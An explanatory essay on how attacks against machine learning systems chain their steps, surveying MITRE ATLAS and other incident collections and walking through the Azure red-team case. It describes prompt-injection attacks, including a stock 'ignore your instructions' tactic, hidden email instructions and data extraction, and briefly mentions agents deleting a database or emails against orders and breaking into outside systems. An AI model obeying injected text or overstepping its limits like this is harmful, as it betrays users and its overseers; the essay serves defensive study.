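# Learning from real-world case studies how attacks on machine learning systems combine their steps

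## Attacks on machine learning and the terms used to describe them

Machine learning is a way of making software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects many emails, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and runs a training algorithm on them. This produces a model, which is a file of numbers used to compute a spam score for any new email. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that make such systems fail, leak information or serve an attacker, and of defences against those attacks.

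Spam filters were among the first systems studied in research on attacks against machine learning. In 2004, researchers showed that altered emails could get past the simple classifiers of the day, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST. The guide counts more than 11,000 papers in the field published between 2021 and July 2024. Most academic papers examine a model on its own, but an attack on a working product often takes several steps, some of which may involve no machine learning.

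### The system around the model

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. In the training environment, developers gather data and feed it through a training pipeline, the code and machines that produce the model file. In the operation environment, the model runs inside an application. People and other programs reach it through an interface, usually with an account, and the application may connect it to databases, document stores or tools such as an email client. Many developers retrain a model on what its users send it, so data also flows back to the training environment.

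The model's behaviour depends on all of these parts, so an attacker can target any of them. Someone who can add to the training data can change what the model learns. Someone who can edit the pipeline's code can change the model without touching the data. Someone who steals the model file can study it in private for as long as they need. An ordinary customer can submit inputs through the interface and see the outputs. Someone who steals an account can do whatever its owner was allowed to do. If the model reads web pages, anyone who can write one has a way to send it input.

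Some of these parts lie outside the organisation that runs the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), and 48.1% reported that they take a model from a third party and train it further for their own purpose. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, testers at Microsoft, found in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the most effective attacks often combine several tactics against several weaknesses of the surrounding system.

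### The basic types of attack

Evasion means changing an input, without changing the model, so that the model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake web pages that trick people into giving up passwords. The researchers looked through 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had apparently altered to fool it, using methods as simple as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

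A poisoning attack changes a model through its training. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift what its spam filter had learned, so that later malicious emails would get through. This could work only because Google kept updating the filter on newly received mail. If developers train a model once and then freeze it, an attacker would have to alter the data before training.

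In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to work out the model's inner details or build a copy. For example, a company could subscribe to a rival's house-price estimator, submit thousands of addresses, and train its own model on the estimates. Even an inexact copy may be worth selling, or it may serve as a proxy model, a stand-in for the target on which an attacker can prepare an attack offline. Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks".

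Prompt injection works against language models, which produce text in response to other text. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it has fetched as one stream of words, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words are commands. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an old weakness of conventional software, in which attackers get a computer to run data as if it were code.

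In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types in the instructions. People on the social network X did this for fun to accounts they suspected were bots. They told the accounts to ignore their instructions and do something silly, and some bots did so. One stock phrase of this kind worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. A scammer sends that person a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them while preparing its summary and presents a malicious link. The scammer only has to send an email and does not need an account on the assistant.

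### Tactics, techniques, procedures and chains

These names describe single moves. Security analysts describe whole attacks with three other terms. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional cyberattacks kept by the American non-profit MITRE, made these terms familiar, and MITRE ATLAS, its sister collection for attacks on AI systems, uses them too. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, and a procedure is what the attacker did in one case to carry out the technique.

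In a hypothetical attack, a spammer wants the accounts department of a mid-sized firm to pay a fake invoice, but must first get it past a commercial spam filter.

| Tactic | Technique | Procedure | What the step supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Searching public material about the victim | Read the firm's job advertisements, one of which named its spam filter | Knowledge: which product to study |
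| Model access | Using the product as a customer | Opened a trial account with the filter's vendor | Access: a spam score for any message submitted |
| Attack preparation | Training a proxy model | Submitted several thousand messages and trained a stand-in on their scores | Material: a copy to test against offline |
| Attack preparation | Crafting an input for evasion | Reworded the invoice until the stand-in rated it harmless | Material: an invoice likely to pass |
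| Initial access | Evading the model | Emailed the invoice to the accounts department | Access: a message in an employee's inbox |
| Impact | Fraud | Persuaded the employee to pay | Money |

Tactics, techniques and procedures can vary independently. Another spammer could carry out the first technique with a different procedure, by reading the vendor's list of customers. A third could use a different technique to reach the same goal, by telephoning the firm and asking. A single technique can also serve more than one tactic. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the Microsoft team first used prompt injection for reconnaissance, to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used indirect prompt injection to have the application write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to take private user data out of the system.

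The table's second column lists techniques, and a defender can check whether the firm is exposed to each one. The last column shows how the techniques form an attack chain, a set of steps in which earlier ones supply the access, knowledge or material that later ones need. The spammer needed the job advertisement to know which vendor to approach, the trial account to get the scores, and the scores to train the stand-in.

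Describing an attack as a chain rather than a list of steps lets readers ask what happens to the rest of the attack if one step fails. If the vendor stopped offering trial accounts, for example, the spammer's attack would still be possible but less reliable. The spammer might build a stand-in from public collections of spam, without querying the filter, but this stand-in would probably resemble the real product less closely. An invoice that fools the stand-in may not fool the firm's filter. Whether an attack carries over from one model to another depends partly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the stand-in is.

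The order of the steps in an attack is a poor guide to which steps depend on others. If the spammer had registered a convincing web address after training the stand-in and before rewording the invoice, a timeline would show the registration between the two, even though the spammer needed the address only to send the invoice, not to reword it.

Individual steps in a chain can also look innocent, such as reading job advertisements or opening a trial account. *ChainWatch* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are language-model systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An intruder using an agent might check which tools it has, read some settings, open a configuration file and send the contents to an outside address. *ChainWatch* describes this pattern as "each step legitimate in isolation; the sequence clearly malicious".

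Many guides to adversarial machine learning cover only part of a chain like the spammer's. Kiribuchi and colleagues draw arrows from the results of some attacks to the later attacks they make possible, such as from extraction to evasion. But they assume that ordinary security is already in place and leave out conventional break-ins. The NIST guide likewise leaves attacks on the computing platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is sensible for defining terms, but it means that an attack that begins with a stolen password and ends with a fooled classifier is covered partly in one literature and partly in another. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends that testers take the AI-specific steps of a scenario from ATLAS and the steps around them from ATT&CK.

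### Why laboratory papers leave the early steps out

A research paper on an attack normally starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change, and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. Researchers then measure how well one technique works under those conditions. This approach is useful because a white-box test shows how a defence holds up against the worst case, and a study that varied everything at once would be hard to interpret.

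However, this result holds only if the attacker already has a good stand-in for the filter. Suppose a paper reports that, with a good stand-in, reworded messages pass the filter 90% of the time. If a spammer has only a 20% chance of obtaining one, the two steps together succeed 18% of the time. The paper measures only the second step and assumes the first has succeeded, so no improvement to the experiment would reveal how likely a spammer is to obtain a good stand-in.

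Grosse and colleagues compared such assumptions with practice. Their respondents reported what outsiders could reach:

- Training data was open to outsiders in 6.6% of cases. Of the 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 had the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of it.
- Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. The model itself was closed to them in 75.5%.
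- Eight black-box evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents allowed. Far more allowed no queries at all (36.5%), fewer than 100 (15.5%) or an unlimited number (15.6%).

The 6.6% covers only the finished training data. Someone could still tamper with public data before a company collects it. The survey also found that, among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources. The access figures count only access that organisations grant, not access gained by breaking in. The 4.1% therefore shows how often an attacker would need some earlier step, which the papers do not describe, to reach a system with full knowledge of its model. It does not estimate how many systems an attacker could reach that way.

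Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that actual attackers use simple tactics while researchers refine mathematical ones, and this still holds in 2026 for at least some kinds of system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns models that look for intruders in network traffic. It points out that a real attacker has no white-box access to such a detector, which was not designed for outsiders to query. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) surveys 34 works on attacking and defending systems that search the web and write up what they find. Of these, 55.9% ran their tests on simulated or offline collections of pages and 32.4% on the real web. None carried out a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product.

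### Vulnerabilities, exercises and incidents

Evidence about the early steps has to come from attacks actually carried out against a whole system, and it matters who carried them out and why. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes an attack possible, whether or not anyone uses it. In the invented case, one vulnerability is that the vendor gives exact spam scores to anyone with a trial account. A threat actor is a person or group that attacks for its own ends and without the owner's consent, as the spammer does. Microsoft's testers use "actor" more broadly, to include ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

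ATLAS uses "incident" for a real attack and "exercise" for a demonstration by researchers or a red team, which is a group that attacks a system to find its flaws. The spammer's fraud is an incident. If a university group had trained the stand-in, got a harmless message past the filter and told the vendor, that would have been an exercise, although it would have used the same vulnerability and most of the same techniques.

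An exercise can still involve a live product. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which draws most of its cases from ATLAS, has a category for attacks that academics carried out without malice, some of them on production systems. Incidents and exercises differ in the attacker's purpose. An incident shows that somebody thought the attack worth the trouble and the risk, while an exercise shows that skilled people could do it, sometimes with help that a criminal would not have had. For example, a red team working for the owner may start with an employee's account, in which case the first step of its attack, getting access, is as much an assumption as any in a laboratory paper.

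## Which collections of cases exist and how to choose among them

MITRE ATLAS breaks each of its cases into ordered steps, so it is the natural place to start looking for attack chains. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of tactics and techniques that MITRE, Microsoft and other partners created in October 2020. The partners published a few cases with the table, and how they chose those cases limits what readers can conclude from the collection.

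### How ATLAS began and grew

The project's *Case Studies Page* presents the first cases as "real world attacks on production ML systems". It lists four ways in which the partners wanted the cases to vary:

- The attack could be evasion, poisoning, copying a model, or exploiting an ordinary software flaw.
- The attacker could be an average user, a security researcher, a machine learning researcher or a fully equipped red team.
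- The model could run as a paid online service, on rented cloud machines, on a company's own machines, or on a device in the field.
- The system could serve a security purpose, such as filtering email, or some other purpose, such as chatting.

The first list had seven cases, with an eighth still to be written. Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post abuse. Two researchers copied the security company Proofpoint's email filter and used the copy to get messages past the original. In three exercises, teams at Microsoft and Bosch attacked their own companies' systems. An outside researcher registered as a user of the code repository of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, and found keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. Finally, two researchers built their own version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model.

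The last two cases fit the page's description loosely. The GPT-2 researchers worked from public documentation, without accessing OpenAI's systems. The partners noted that the Clearview AI case involved no adversarial machine learning, and concluded from it that protecting a model starts with ordinary security.

The partners selected cases for variety, so readers can't use the proportions in this list to estimate how common each type of attack is. For example, three of the seven cases are companies testing their own systems, and the four types of attacker don't include criminals.

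In June 2021 the matrix became ATLAS, with its own website and 13 case studies, according to MITRE's release notes (2021). By October MITRE had added two more, one about hidden backdoors in mobile apps and one about antivirus software. The collection then grew slowly, reaching 33 cases in September 2025, including one added that month from a user's submission (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

The later figures come from organisations other than MITRE. The usual figure for November 2025 is 42 cases, which comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. A reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS* repeats 42 for February 2026, but warns that counts from this period come mainly from the vendor rather than MITRE's own list of changes. The same page mentions a case numbered 50 that was already in use that February. MITRE numbers its cases from zero, so unless it skipped some numbers,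 it had at least 51 cases by then and the figure of 42 was out of date.

*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, reports 57 cases in the ATLAS release of 27 May 2026. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gave the same figure on 19 August. CyberDefenders also counts about 101 techniques in the May release, which matches the data file that MITRE (2026) published and is a reason to trust its count of cases too.

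MITRE is the best source for the current number of ATLAS cases because it now publishes a release every month, and secondary figures quickly go out of date. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares AI incident databases in a table updated to July 2026, but it still lists 31 cases for ATLAS, fewer than MITRE had ten months earlier. MITRE puts all its cases in one list in a public data file, according to the project description reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms. A reader can download the newest file, count the entries, and cite the release along with the count.

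If the count of 57 is right, ATLAS gained 24 cases between September 2025 and May 2026, after gaining 18 in the four years before. An increase in attacks may be part of the reason, but MITRE also changed how it collects cases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 partner organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. The project produced more than 20 new cases and made it easier for outsiders to submit their own. The growth therefore reflects the effort of ATLAS's contributors at least as much as the activity of attackers.

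### What other collections count as one entry

Most other collections are much larger than ATLAS, mainly because their entries don't have to describe attacks. Some record harmful events, whether or not an attack caused them. Others record weaknesses in software or models, including those that nobody has exploited.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the event collections. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, calls it "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports on AI mishaps". Each incident has a number, under which the editors file press reports about it. Anyone can submit an incident, and the editors also search for ones they missed. The database's examples of an incident are a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that crashes a market, and a face recognition system that leads police to arrest an innocent person, none of which requires an attacker.

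The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a broader monitor. It draws on news and research papers and takes no submissions from users. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or a violation of rights.

Both collections mainly serve safety, which means protecting people from AI systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that security means protecting a system from malicious people. A security report therefore needs more information about the attacker. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose cases in which their own agents broke into outside systems, but these cases have no outside attacker.

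Huntr, the AI Risk Database and AVID mostly record weaknesses. On Huntr, registered users report flaws in AI software. MITRE's AI Risk Database also takes submissions and focuses on AI security. Bieringer and colleagues classify the entries in both as reproducible, meaning another person can test whether the weakness is real.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes from a US non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. AVID's *Database* contains reports, which each cover one concrete occurrence with evidence, and vulnerabilities, which cover failures that recur. AVID also accepts unintentional failures, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the example of a record about gender bias in a language model. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* contrasts AVID with ATLAS, which covers intentional attacks. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes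 a relaunch in which the organisation paused new vulnerability records because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

A count of vulnerabilities does not measure how many attacks have occurred. Bieringer and colleagues point out that one vulnerability may lead to several incidents and one incident may involve several vulnerabilities. A vulnerability that ten criminals exploited would be one entry in a catalogue of vulnerabilities and up to ten in a catalogue of incidents, while one that nobody exploited would appear only in the first. Their proposed reporting scheme records vulnerabilities and incidents separately and links them. The European standards body ETSI has adopted the scheme as the basis for a standard.

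OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, keeps a list of cases involving AI agents, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, that mixes attacks, weaknesses and accidents. A version from autumn 2025 has 17 rows. Each row has a short summary of the impact, codes for the type of threat, and room for links to the vendor, the public record of the flaw and the discoverer. One row covers EchoLeak, a demonstration that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data. Another covers a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

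Anyone can propose a row on the code-sharing site GitHub. ppcvote (2026) quotes the conditions in *ASI Tracker*, a proposal for three new rows. Among other conditions, an entry must concern agents rather than simple chatbots and must analyse the threats specific to agents. OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups with more room for explanation. In the edition for April to June 2025, OWASP (2025) promises a breakdown of each attack with possible countermeasures, and includes research findings as well as documented exploits. The most recent edition covers July to September 2026.

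Companies that do not want to publish an incident can use AI Incident Sharing, a restricted scheme that MITRE launched in September 2024. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes how trusted contributors both give and receive anonymised data on real incidents, and compares the scheme to one in aviation that lets competitors share safety data. Outsiders cannot browse the reports, so they cannot tell how many there are or how thorough they are.

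| Collection | What one entry records | Size and date | Who submits | Who selects or checks | Ordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack or a demonstration | 57 reported, May 2026 | MITRE, partner organisations, the public | MITRE | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful event, with press reports | Incident numbers up to 1618, July 2026 | Anyone; the editors also search | Its editors | No |
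| AVID | One failure, or a recurring type of failure | Over 1,500, July 2026 | Anyone; AVID also imports records | AVID | No |
| OECD monitor | An event or hazard involving AI | Over 16,600, July 2026 | Nobody; it draws on news and papers | OECD | No |
| Huntr | A flaw in AI software | Over 2,300, July 2026 | Registered users | Others can reproduce the flaw | Only to reproduce the flaw |
| AI Risk Database | A weakness in the security of AI | Over 2,000, July 2026 | Registered users | Others can reproduce the weakness | Only to reproduce the weakness |
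| AI Incident Sharing | A real incident, anonymised | No public count | Trusted contributors | MITRE runs the scheme | Not open to the public |
| OWASP agent list | An exploit, flaw or accident involving an agent | 17, autumn 2025 | Anyone, through GitHub | OWASP's maintainers | No |

The sizes for AVID, the OECD monitor, Huntr and the AI Risk Database come from Bieringer and colleagues. They also list three smaller academic collections: one of 200 deepfake incidents, one of 136 reproducible failures of language models, and one of 32 incidents from anonymous reports.

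### Why size misleads

The OECD monitor is less useful than ATLAS for studying attack chains, although it held more than 16,600 entries in July 2026, roughly 290 times as many as ATLAS reportedly had. Most of the monitor's entries involve no attacker and none is broken into steps, so a researcher would have to find the attacks among the other harms and then reconstruct each one from news articles.

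Finding attacks on machine learning systems in the AIID means sorting through many incidents of other kinds. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme. The largest groups are scams and impersonation (27) and political influence (25). Only 11 incidents, or 7%, fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

Even among those 11, only some are attacks on AI systems. At least three are, including one in which someone used a Morse code message to make a trading bot hand over $200,000 in tokens. In at least three others, criminals used AI as a tool, for example to build fake websites. At least three more involve no attacker, including one in which an agent reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite orders to stop.

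The AIID's totals also depend on where its editors look. The same batch contains at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, more than the whole group on agents and cybersecurity, because Atherton noticed reports of faked media around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. In the previous three months, when the database gained 109 incidents, Atherton had run similar searches in other Balkan and south-eastern European news sources. These searches fill gaps, since English-language media had missed many of the events. But Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a place or period.

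AVID's report count is high for a different reason. The first 58 reports it numbered for 2026 are notices of known software flaws, many of them ordinary ones such as a missing permission check. At least 50 consecutive later reports cover one model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A single automated testing program generated all of them, one for each type of test. Comparing AVID with ATLAS by size would therefore count one scan of one model as much as 50 complete attacks.

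Other lists gather records from many sources. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* indexes more than 7,000 entries and links each one to ATLAS's techniques. These links sort the entries by type but do not establish the order of the steps. Merging collections can also duplicate events. For instance, AVID's software can import ATLAS's cases directly, so a merged list may contain the same attack under two names.

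Even a carefully made collection may cover a different subject. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists attacks in which criminals used AI against ordinary targets, whereas ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 cyberattacks, graded by the strength of the evidence: 146 confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. Only 57 had reports from two or more independent publishers. The site counts published reports, so it omits attacks that nobody wrote about.

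### The same event in different collections

Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, appears in both ATLAS and the AIID. Tay learned from its conversations, so when a group of users coordinated to send it abusive messages, it began to post similar material. Microsoft took it down within about a day.

The ATLAS version, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, labels the event an incident and identifies the attackers as users of the message board 4chan. It describes four steps and maps them to four techniques, under tactics that include gaining access to the model and making a lasting change. This account shows that users could change Tay's behaviour only because Microsoft had designed it to learn from strangers.

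The AIID lists the same event as Incident 6, under a title that describes the harm, "Microsoft's TayBot Allegedly Posts Racist, Sexist, and Anti-Semitic Content to Twitter". The entry lists no steps or techniques, but it collects 28 press reports. One is the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), whose subtitle is about who is responsible when a machine learns to be evil. Readers who want to know what Tay posted, how people reacted or whom they blamed will find much more here than in ATLAS.

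The press reports can also help settle doubts about the ATLAS version. In 2020 the *Case Studies Page* attributed the attack to "average users of Twitter", while the current record attributes it to users of 4chan. The first description suggests a loose crowd, and the second a group that organised elsewhere. The steps alone do not show which is more accurate, but reports from 2016 might.

A theft from AIXBT, a cryptocurrency AI agent, shows a different problem. In March 2025, an attacker got into the agent's control dashboard and added two fraudulent instructions to its task queue. The agent then transferred 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000. The AIID lists the theft as Incident 1003, and in May 2026 a GitHub user, ppcvote, proposed it for OWASP's list.

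ppcvote argued that the loss needed both the break-in and the false instructions. The proposal therefore classifies the theft first as an abuse of identity and privileges, and second as a hijacking of the agent's goal. The classification matters because the press sometimes described the theft as if someone had merely talked the agent into paying. A reader who saw only the second label might try to protect an agent by filtering its messages, and leave the dashboard open. Two labels still do not show which step came first, so a reader has to get the order from the prose.

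If OWASP accepts the proposal, the theft will appear in two collections. ppcvote found no vendor statement or public vulnerability record and cites the AIID entry for the analysis, so both entries would rest on the same press reports and the second would not corroborate the first.

### Which collection suits which question

The firm in the earlier example, which a spammer tried to defraud with a fake invoice, could use several of these collections for different purposes.

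The firm should begin with ATLAS to learn how an attacker might get past its email filter, because the Proofpoint case is close to its own situation. The researchers collected the scores that the filter gave to emails, trained a copy on them, looked for weaknesses in the copy, and then used what they had learned against the live product. No other public collection in the table routinely sets out attacks step by step like this. ATLAS is also the best choice for comparing many attacks, since every case is in one file and uses the same names for techniques.

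If the firm wants to know whether software it already uses has a known weakness, 57 cases are far too few. It should search Huntr, the AI Risk Database and AVID for the product's name. A larger collection is better for this purpose because it is more likely to include the product.

The AIID is the better source for the consequences of an incident, such as who was harmed, what the company said and whether anyone went to court. A lawyer or journalist might start there, while a security engineer might turn to it after ATLAS to find the original reports. The OECD monitor can show how news coverage of AI harms varies between countries or over time, as long as the reader treats it as a record of coverage, not of attacks.

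Suppose the firm then gives an AI agent access to its accounts. New attacks on agents may appear in OWASP's list and quarterly round-ups before anyone has written a full case. The firm should follow the links there to the people who found the attacks, because a one-line summary will rarely explain what access the attacker needed. If the firm is concerned about criminals who use AI to write better fake invoices, *AI Hacking Incidents* is more relevant than ATLAS.

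If the firm is attacked and does not want to publish the details, it could apply to join AI Incident Sharing. Membership would also let it see other companies' reports that do not appear in the public collections.

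## How to read a case record and check it against its sources

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, stores each case as a set of fields describing the whole attack and a list of its steps. Curators often wrote both from other people's accounts, some of which are not public, so a reader has to work out how much evidence supports each entry.

A 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team is one of the oldest cases and a good one to practise on. The team set out to disrupt an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, by attacking the machine learning model the service relied on.

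### The fields that describe a case

| Field | Entry for the Azure case | What the field records |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and name | AML.CS0010, Microsoft Azure Service Disruption | A fixed label for citing the case |
| Summary | Two sentences on the aim and the mix of techniques | The attack in brief |
| Type | Exercise | Incident or exercise |
| Actor | Microsoft AI Red Team | Who attacked |
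| Target | Internal Microsoft Azure Service | What they attacked |
| Reporter | Empty | Who made the attack known |
| Date and precision | 2020, to the year | When the attack happened |
| Created and modified | 23 October 2020 and 14 March 2025 | When MITRE created and last edited the record |
| References | None | Sources and background reading |

Several of these fields can mislead. The file stores a full date even when MITRE knows only the year, so the Azure case is dated 1 January 2020, with a note that only the year counts. MITRE's own exercise against a face identification service has the same date, but its note marks the date as exact to the day, which is probably a mistake. The record of an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product, gives 7 September 2019. That can't be when the attack took place, because the record cites a blog post in which the researchers described it seven weeks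 earlier, on 18 July.

According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, a guide to an older version of the file, the ATLAS website automatically checks uploaded cases against a schema, a set of rules for the form of each field. This check does not catch errors such as a wrong date entered in the right form.

The type label is easier to interpret alongside the actor field. MITRE labels the Clearview AI case an incident, although the actor field names researchers at the security company spiderSilk. Under ATLAS's usual distinction, it would be an exercise. The case on MathGPT, a web application that used a language model to answer mathematics questions, has the label "exercise", but its summary uses the phrase "in this incident".

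The target field may also name more than the team attacked. In one case, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks tested a detector for malicious network traffic. They built a model similar to their company's product and adjusted inputs "until the model was evaded". The target field names the product, but the summary doesn't make clear whether the team fooled the product or only the similar model.

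Some references in a case record don't document the attack. The Palo Alto Networks case cites a single academic paper, from which the team took the design of its model. The evidence that the attack worked is the record's own summary, which presumably came from the team because it uses "we". Four of the first 13 cases in the file cite nothing.

ATLAS case records have no fields for some useful information. Bieringer and colleagues propose a reporting scheme that covers who had access to the data, the model and its queries; which defences were in place but failed; and whether the attack could affect other systems. A reader of ATLAS has to look for these details in the summary, the steps or the original disclosure.

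### How ATLAS stores the steps

Each step has a number, a tactic, a technique, a short description of the procedure, and a field called "leads-to" that points to what comes next. The file lists the steps by the technique's catalogue number, so the last step of the Azure attack appears third. Anyone working from the file should first sort the steps by step number.

MITRE assigns a tactic to each step separately. The technique "Evade AI Model" is under Impact in the Azure case and under Defense Evasion in an exercise in which the security company Kaspersky attacked its own malware detector. It is under Initial Access in the case of a man who used wigs and forged driving licences to get past the identity-checking service ID.me and claim unemployment benefits. A reader who searched only for the tactic Defense Evasion would find just one of these three cases.

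The "leads-to" field can hold more than one step, so the format allows branches. In the Azure case, however, each step leads only to the next. The record therefore shows the order of the steps, but a reader still has to work out which steps depended on which earlier ones.

### What the maturity grades measure

In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity grade to every technique, to show how strong the evidence for its use is:

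- A technique is *feasible* if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting.
- It is *demonstrated* if a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- It is *realized* if a threat actor has used it in a real incident against such a system.

ATLAS's users can now filter techniques by grade, as Cunningham and Dotter report.

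The grade applies to the technique because it draws on evidence from anywhere, while the type label describes a single case. For example, Microsoft's exercise against a product for running AI on local devices includes the technique "Acquire Public AI Artifacts", which is graded "realized". The grade means that a threat actor has used the technique in some incident, but the Microsoft case is still an exercise.

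For the same reason, the grades of the steps can't be combined into a grade for the chain. Suppose one criminal has stolen a login, another has copied a model, and a third has fooled a classifier. All three techniques would be graded "realized" even if nobody had ever combined them. One incident is enough for the highest grade, so the grade also doesn't show how often a technique is used or succeeds.

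A general technique can have a higher grade than some of its specific forms. "Search Open Technical Databases", the first technique in the Azure case, is graded "demonstrated". Of its three specific forms, searching pre-print repositories is also graded "demonstrated", but searching journals and technical blogs are each graded only "feasible". A claim about one form should use that form's grade.

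The grades also depend on correct type labels. If the Clearview AI case were the only incident recorded for a technique, that technique's grade of "realized" would be based on researchers' work.

### The Azure attack as a dependency graph

The record describes each of the eight steps in one sentence. The second column below gives ATLAS's label for each step, and the other columns come from working out what each step needed and what it supplied.

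| Step | Tactic and technique | What it required | What it produced | Later steps that used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance: Search Open Technical Databases | Published research or documents | Knowledge of the model | Probably 3 |
| 2 | Initial Access: Valid Accounts | A working login | Access to the network | 3, perhaps 6 |
| 3 | Collection: AI Artifact Collection | Network access and permission to read the files | The model file and training data | 4 and 5 |
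| 4 | Exfiltration: Exfiltration via Cyber Means | The files and a way to move them | Copies outside the network | Perhaps 5 |
| 5 | AI Attack Staging: White-Box Optimization | The model and data | Inputs that the model should misjudge | 7 and 8 |
| 6 | AI Model Access: AI Model Inference API Access | An exposed interface | A way to send inputs to the live model | 7 and 8 |
| 7 | AI Attack Staging: Verify Attack | The inputs and the interface | Confirmation that the inputs work in production | Perhaps 8 |
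| 8 | Impact: Evade AI Model | The inputs and the interface | Misclassification in production | None |

To turn this table into a dependency graph, the reader checks, for each pair of steps, whether the team could have carried out the later one, in the way the record describes, without the earlier one. If not, the reader joins them with a solid line. A dotted line means that the earlier step helped but was not necessary, or that the record is too brief to tell.

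```
1 Research ....> 3 Files found ----------> 5 Inputs ---+
                 ^     |                   ^           |
                 |     +--> 4 Copies ......:           +--> 8 Evasion
2 Account -------+                                     |    ^
  :                                                    |    :
  :............> 6 Interface --------------------------+--> 7 Trial
```

The vertical line on the right joins the inputs from step 5 with the interface from step 6 because steps 7 and 8 each need both.

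The graph differs from the record's straight line in several places. The record puts preparing the inputs before gaining access to the interface, but the team could have done these in either order, since neither step relied on the other. The team learned from the trial in step 7 that the inputs would work, but they could have skipped it and taken the risk. Step 4 was needed only if the team prepared the inputs outside Microsoft's network, because someone working inside could have used the files where they were.

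These differences affect what a defender would do. If Microsoft had stopped ordinary accounts from reading the model file and training data, steps 3, 4 and 5 would have failed. An attacker could still have sent trial inputs through the interface and learned from the answers, but that would have been a different attack and easier to detect. If Microsoft had closed the interface instead, the team would still have had working inputs but no way to submit them.

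### Comparing the record with other accounts

The graph is only as reliable as the eight sentences it is based on, so the next step is normally to read the original disclosure. The Azure record doesn't cite one, so a reader has to look for other accounts.

The entry in AVID (2023), a second database, does not help check the ATLAS record, because it repeats ATLAS's summary almost word for word and gives its class as "ATLAS Case Study".

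An older version of the record, on the 2020 *Case Studies Page*, is more useful. It names Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group as the reporter, which the current record omits, and gives the source as "None". It describes the attack in four steps: the team researched the model, used an account to find the files, prepared inputs offline and replayed them through the interface. It doesn't mention copying the files out of the network or a separate trial. Microsoft may have supplied those details later, or a curator may have inferred them when dividing the story into ATLAS's techniques. Since the current record cites nothing, steps 4 and 7 are less certain than the rest.

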